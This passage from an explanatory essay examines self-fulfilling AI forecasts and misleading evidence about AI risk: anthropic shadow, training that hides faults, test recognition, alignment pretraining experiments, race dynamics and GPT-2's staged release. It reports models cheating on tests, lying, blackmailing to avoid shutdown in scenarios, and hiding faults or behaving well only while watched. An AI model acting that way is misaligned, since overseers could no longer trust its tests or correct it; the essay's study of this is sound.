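The evidence for the effect of computing is better. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of AI research is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is the amount of effective labour and C the amount of computing power. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year. By this formula, the tripling alone multiplies research inputs by about 1.6 a year, while a doubling would multiply them by about 1.4. If forecasts were the only reason computing power tripled instead of doubling, they would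 have raised that year's research inputs by about 20%. That would be a large effect, but more than half of the year's growth would have happened anyway.

It is harder to show that forecasts influence spending. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide by the think tank CFG, gives other reasons why technology firms are spending hundreds of billions on AI. The spending fits well with their cloud computing businesses, and customers already want more AI services than the firms can supply. That unmet demand is a reason to expand even without a forecast. But large data centres take time to build, so firms must still guess what demand will be when they open, and forecasts could affect that guess.

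Todd's record is an indirect test of whether forecasts fulfill themselves. If they did, progress should have stayed close to what people predicted, but it outran most forecasts. Investors may listen mainly to company leaders, however, and progress came fairly close to what the leaders predicted. This fits the self-fulfilling account, but the leaders also know what their laboratories are building and how much they plan to spend, so their forecasts could be accurate even if no investor acted on them. As with the waiter's tips, we can't tell from the result alone whether the leaders predicted it or helped cause it.

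METR spent 11 weeks investigating at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI itself.

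The estimate of twice the previous pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers can't check much of the evidence behind them.

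Even if METR is right, forecasts could still affect AI progress by raising spending. METR's finding concerns the change in pace, so computing power could still be responsible for much of the progress before that change. Training the AI that now speeds up research also took money. A better test would look for forecasts that became famous for reasons unrelated to their quality and check whether spending rose afterwards.

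If forecasts of AI progress came true partly because investors acted on them, the forecasts' record is a poor guide to what would happen if investors pulled out, just as Manager B's 80% is a poor guide to how employees would do without mentors. Someone who only wants to predict progress while investment continues may not need to know whether the forecasts are self-fulfilling.

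## Arguments and experiments on misleading feedback about AI risk

People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics found out within a couple of years. Those who underestimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity may never get such feedback, because no one would survive to learn from the disaster. People who overestimate that chance also get poor feedback, since a year without a disaster doesn't rule one out the next year.

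Experience could mislead people about AI risk in at least four ways, and some have much better support than others.

| Possible distortion | How it could mislead | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Survivorship | Nobody observes an extinction, so the record always looks clean | Mathematical argument |
| Hidden failures | Developers fix the faults they notice and keep the rest | Argument, plus some reports from AI companies |
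| Self-fulfilling fears | Talk of dangerous AI, or of a race to build it, makes the danger more likely | Experiments on small models for the first, argument for the second |
| Self-defeating warnings | A warning prompts precautions, and then looks mistaken | Argument and a historical case |

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies the idea of survivorship bias to disasters that could kill everyone. It mainly covers natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and lists AI only as one of several human-made risks.

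Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. Survivors will then find the catastrophe in their past with probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a catastrophe (P = 0.5), and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). The catastrophe strikes 500 planets and leaves survivors on 50 of them. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, counting the 500 that were not struck, and only 50 of those 550, about 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. The true chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the historical record for events that would certainly have killed us.

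One remedy is to find evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived. Astronomers can count the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit instead of relying on craters on Earth. We have nothing similar to count for AI, because we know of no other civilisation that has built it.

### What survival itself tells us

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning leaves out a large piece of evidence, which is survival itself. Survival is a reason to think that deadly catastrophes are rare, even though nobody could have observed the alternative. The formula omits this evidence because it assumes survival and predicts only what survivors will see.

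An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose supervolcanoes erupt in either half of all periods or one in 11, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. We have survived 11 periods and find traces of exactly one eruption.

| | Eruptions in half of periods | Eruptions in 1 period in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |
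| Chance of surviving and finding exactly one | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The second row shows Ćirković and colleagues' effect, where a single eruption favours the more dangerous world by about four to one. But survival favours the calmer world by about 280 to one. Together, the two favour the calmer world by about 72 to one, so the observed rate is still a reasonable guide.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who has watched Earth from a safe distance. She would have existed whatever happened here, so her view of our history has no anthropic shadow. Jill and a person on Earth know the same facts about past eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions about the risk.

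The dispute depends on how the survivors came to be in the sample. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet can't credit the diet with their survival, because he would have found centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Denrell's surviving firms are like the first group, since the researcher looked for firms that were still open. Thomas thinks humanity's record is more informative than the record of those firms. His case relies partly on a disputed view of how people should reason about chance when the outcome affects how many people exist, and he expects some readers to reject it.

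Even if Thomas is right, his argument gives little reassurance about AI, because it requires a long record of a hazard that stays the same. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years. According to a 2019 estimate that Thomas discusses, that record is about a million times as likely if the natural extinction risk is one in 100 million a year as it is if the risk is seven in 100,000. Surviving ten years alongside capable AI would be only 1.7 times as likely if the risk were zero as it would be if the risk were 5% a year. Even that comparison assumes the AI of those ten years could have killed everyone. If it couldn't, we would have survived it however dangerous stronger systems are, so our survival wouldn't be evidence about them.

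A clean record on AI is weak evidence of safety, mainly because the record is short and comes from less capable systems. The anthropic shadow adds little to this, and it doesn't support the belief that the risk must be high, because a missing record leaves the risk unknown.

### Faults that training could hide

Engineers correct the failures of most machines one at a time. For AI, this approach would rely on smaller failures giving a warning before any catastrophe. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI researcher John Wentworth gives reasons to doubt that it will work for alignment, the task of making AI systems act as people intend.

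Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The easiest way to earn the money is to stop the software from reporting errors. Customers have as many problems as before, but the executive sees fewer. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same flaw. In this common method, people rate an AI system's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Training therefore reduces the faults that raters notice, but also favours behaviour they wrongly think is good. This could happen even in quite weak systems with no intent to deceive.

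The argument has a mild version and a strong one. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which raters can see 80. In the mild version, training removes 72 of the visible faults, leaving 8 visible and 20 hidden. The system is much safer, but a developer who counts only visible faults will think it has improved by 90% when it has improved by 72%. In the strong version, training hides those 72 faults from raters instead of removing them. The system is as faulty as before, but the developer sees the same 8 faults as in the mild version. Wentworth expects training to remove some faults and hide others. The developer can't tell from the count how many were removed and how many were hidden, and so can't tell whether training has helped.

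Other faults stay hidden because nobody knows to look for them. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests of the fuel did not reveal the harm. Revealing it would have taken a test lasting decades on a large population, and the fuel's use around the world amounted to such a test.

Wentworth considers the objection that organisations often reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity is still here. He replies that killing everyone was hard with twentieth-century technology. This explains why hidden problems haven't been fatal so far, but it doesn't show how common they will be in AI. He also argues that if AI does kill us, it will probably be because trial and error failed. That may be a good reason for researchers to concentrate on cases where trial and error fails, but it isn't evidence that those cases are likely.

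In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky contrasts AI with cars. A crash test gives a good idea of what would happen in a real crash, and if a fault slips through, the maker can recall the cars. He describes four reasons why a good result in an AI safety test might be less informative:

- The system may have become better at hiding bad behaviour, like the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years while using banned drugs.
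- It may behave well only while people have power over it, like King Lear's daughters before he gave up the throne.
- Today's systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters, so studying them may be like testing human medicines only on mice.
- Future systems may become so much more capable than people that no earlier experience applies.

Only the first of these involves misleading feedback about the system under test. In the other three, the feedback may be accurate, but the learning setting lacks part of the target setting. Karnofsky gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could uncover this by testing cars on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real chance to take over.

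Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the company has seen early signs of models recognising tests. He says its best guess is that this has a fairly minor effect on their behaviour.

These arguments are reasons to be less reassured by a good test result, but they don't make it a bad sign. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and you give it a test that safe systems always pass and dangerous ones pass 90% of the time. A pass should lower your estimate to about 18%. A hundred more tests with the same blind spot might leave it there, so lowering it to 1% would be too optimistic. Raising it to 40% would also be a mistake, unless dangerous systems are more likely to pass than safe ones.

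### The case for learning by trial and error

The opposing view is that AI systems fail often, visibly and mostly with little harm, so developers learn in something close to a kind environment. OpenAI gives the reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If each system resembles the last, releasing one and studying its failures is the best way to make the next one safe, and withholding it would deprive developers of feedback.

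Leike's January 2026 essay gives the most detailed evidence for this view. Early in 2025, several companies' models cheated on programming tests, lied, or resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios where they faced shutdown. Anthropic measures such behaviour with an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the result. By this measure, its models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved over a similar period. Often, simple changes to the training data were enough. Leike reports that harmful action by models working as agents, one kind of misbehaviour Anthropic targeted, fell to essentially zero in September and stayed there.

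This partly answers Wentworth. The auditor searches for faults, so it may find some that human raters would have missed. Leike says that other tests and users' impressions also showed improvement, and a hidden fault would have to escape all of these methods. But if the methods miss the same faults, their agreement adds little evidence. Leike calls the audit very imperfect but the best measure available.

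Researchers can roughly estimate how many faults they are missing by having two teams search separately. If each team finds 20 faults and 10 of them are the same, each team has apparently found about half of all the faults, so the total would be about 40, of which 30 are known. This works only if the faults one team misses are no harder than average for the other to find. Faults that are hard for everyone to find would make the estimate too low, and those are the faults that worry Wentworth.

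OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that both sides could cite. The company gave a limited number of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved its training and monitoring, and restored limited access. Over the next several weeks it saw no serious recurrence. The tests had missed something important, as Karnofsky would expect, but limited use revealed it in time to fix it. OpenAI is reporting its own success, and it can include only the failures that somebody noticed.

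How far this success will extend depends on how much each system differs from the last. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that learning from releases works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would always fit that description.

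Leike also acknowledges that alignment was still "on easy mode" when he wrote, because people could read and understand what models produced. Once they can't, he expects the work to be more like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Before that point, he plans to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one, whose work people can still check, and have it find out how to align stronger systems. A reader raised a good objection in a comment below the essay. Human scientists make different mistakes and correct one another, but many copies of one model may all make the same mistake, in which case adding copies would increase everyone's confidence without reducing the error.

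*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic staff, agrees with Leike that most current models are fairly well aligned. People can therefore accept the same evidence about current models and still disagree about the risk, because that evidence doesn't show how much will carry over to systems that people no longer understand.

### Text about dangerous AI

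Fears about AI could be partly self-fulfilling if language models trained on many accounts of dangerous AI learn to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training several models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

The researchers trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same kind of text with most of the material about AI filtered out. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They used two sets of questions, and the invented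 documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories of bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none on the second set of questions. On average, the ordinary model was already not far from the 50% that random choice would give, and the stories moved it to about 50%. Removing AI text had a larger effect, but the filter took out neutral and favourable accounts of AI as well as frightening ones, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the loss of the frightening ones. The experiment is much better evidence that good examples teach a model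 to choose well than that bad examples teach it to choose badly.

Tice and colleagues then gave their models further training to be helpful and safe, as companies do, and tested them with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples 9%. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what would happen if fears about AI were self-fulfilling. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But when they added such stories only near the end of the initial training, some of the increase in misaligned choices remained after the further training.

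The models were small and much less capable than the best available. Training was so expensive that the researchers couldn't repeat it to see how much the results vary by chance. The test also measured which of two written options a model picked, and the model might act differently during a task. A model could learn from the good examples what people expect an aligned system to answer, so taking the 9% as proof of safety would ignore Karnofsky's first problem.

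Adding good examples worked better than removing AI text, so the results don't suggest that people should stop writing about AI risk, even if frightening text does some harm. Many of the good examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so text can discuss the danger and still help.

### Talk of a race

Fears can also influence the people who build AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, discuss the risks of describing AI development as a race and the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. They accept that describing it this way partly reflects real competition, including companies' rivalry for scarce researchers and China's declared aim of leading the world in AI.

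A simple invented game shows when talk of a race could fulfil itself. Two laboratories each decide whether to test their systems thoroughly or rush. If both test, each gets 4, and if both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each laboratory does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Rushing becomes the better choice when a laboratory thinks the chance that its rival will rush is above one in three. If talk of a race raises a laboratory's estimate of that chance from 20% to 40%, it will rush. Its rival will rush too once it sees this, and both will then think the talk was right.

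Now suppose that rushing ahead of a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Each laboratory will then rush no matter what it believes about the other. Talk of a race, which was dangerous in the first game, is now merely accurate and makes no difference. An observer who sees two laboratories rushing can't tell which game they are playing without learning what each would do if it were confident that the other would wait.

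Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that talk of competition could change behaviour, but they do not measure how much it has. Their argument also poses a problem for anyone who wants to reduce the tension, because a laboratory that dismisses real competition as mere talk may misjudge what its rivals are about to do.

### The harm that GPT-2 didn't cause

Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. When a warning leads to precautions and no harm follows, critics can say the warning was wrong, while supporters can say the precautions worked. This is another treatment effect, like Manager B's mentoring.

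In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers thought the delay was a bid for publicity, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it.

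When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In 2025 the company cited GPT-2 as a case of treating a system with "outsized caution" relative to its power. Nolan reports that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected that releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons along the way was just what the company now recommends. He worried that OpenAI was setting a standard under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify caution.

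The absence of harm after a precaution can't by itself show whether the warning was right. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is right, precautions have a 90% chance of preventing the harm. If no harm occurs, the chance that the warning was right falls only to 47%. A case where nobody took the precautions would be more informative. If a correct warning would lead to visible harm there 80% of the time, and none appears, the chance falls from 50% to about 17%.

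GPT-2 provides a few comparisons of this kind. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had built their own version of the full model at Brown University and released it while OpenAI was still withholding the original. If the full model had been very dangerous, some harm might have followed. But their release came at most about three months before OpenAI's, which left little time for anyone to misuse the copy and be caught.

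A survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University is more useful. They asked people to rate how credible the models' text was on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, and the version that had been public since August scored 6.72. Anyone who wanted to spread false stories in autumn 2019 already had a tool almost as good, so the last stage of the delay probably prevented very little. The medium version, released in May, scored 6.07, so the earlier stages may have mattered more.

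If the precautions had been stopping real attackers, there should also have been signs of people trying to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no cases of misuse. It admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

Once the full model was public, the delay itself could no longer prevent harm. If harm still didn't appear, either the model wasn't very dangerous or people had used the extra time to prepare. One preparation was a program that detected about 95% of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in 100 came from GPT-2, only about 16% of the flagged articles would be GPT-2's. In August OpenAI had said a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The program was too weak to explain much of the lack of harm.

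On this evidence, GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous. That doesn't make the delay a mistake, because OpenAI couldn't have known this in February and a nine-month delay did fairly little harm. The delay also had some influence on other people. CSET describes an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, who had copied the model and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but kept it private after talking to the company and to other researchers.

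The release was partly meant as practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create its own. By that standard, the release could succeed even if GPT-2 was harmless. The warning would have been easier to judge if OpenAI had said in February how much misuse it expected from a full release, and by when.

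Warnings about much larger risks have the same problem. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. If governments made that effort because of such warnings and no disaster followed, many people would probably conclude the risk had never been serious.

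### One event, two lessons

Sometimes the same event makes people on both sides of a debate more confident. OpenAI calls its release of ChatGPT a "Rorschach test", after the inkblots in which people see different things. People who expected AI to advance in sudden leaps thought the release was bad for safety, those who expected gradual progress thought it was a chance to learn, and neither group had to change its mind.

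Researchers' careers can also filter the evidence. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries a hard problem, sees no progress and moves to other work. Bob chooses an easier one, produces results and keeps his funding. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not the easier problems are the important ones. This is close to the hot stove effect, since researchers like Alice leave the hard problem after one discouraging experience.

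Wentworth acknowledges that he assumes, without trying to prove it, that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong problems. His objection also applies to his own solution, which is to recruit physicists because, in his experience, they quickly see ways to start on the hard problems. He thinks a feeling of progress misled Bob, but he doesn't explain how to tell when the physicists' feeling of progress is more reliable.

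He also suggests that the head of an AI company will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory of risk lets the company keep going. That is plausible, but an organisation that raises money to prevent disasters has a similar reason to prefer experts who expect disasters.

A belief is easier to learn from when it makes a specific prediction. In early 2025 Leike wrote an internal memo because he was worried about the misbehaviour of new models. Companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and it was unclear whether they could keep models aligned. Within a year he had evidence that they could, at least for the models of the time, and he wrote that the memo "didn't age well". Optimists could also make predictions that might prove wrong. A company that expects each new model to resemble the last could list the kinds of failure it expects, and how serious they will be, before giving anyone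 access. Failures that weren't on the list, like the ones that made OpenAI pause its long-running model, would then count against that expectation even if nobody was hurt.
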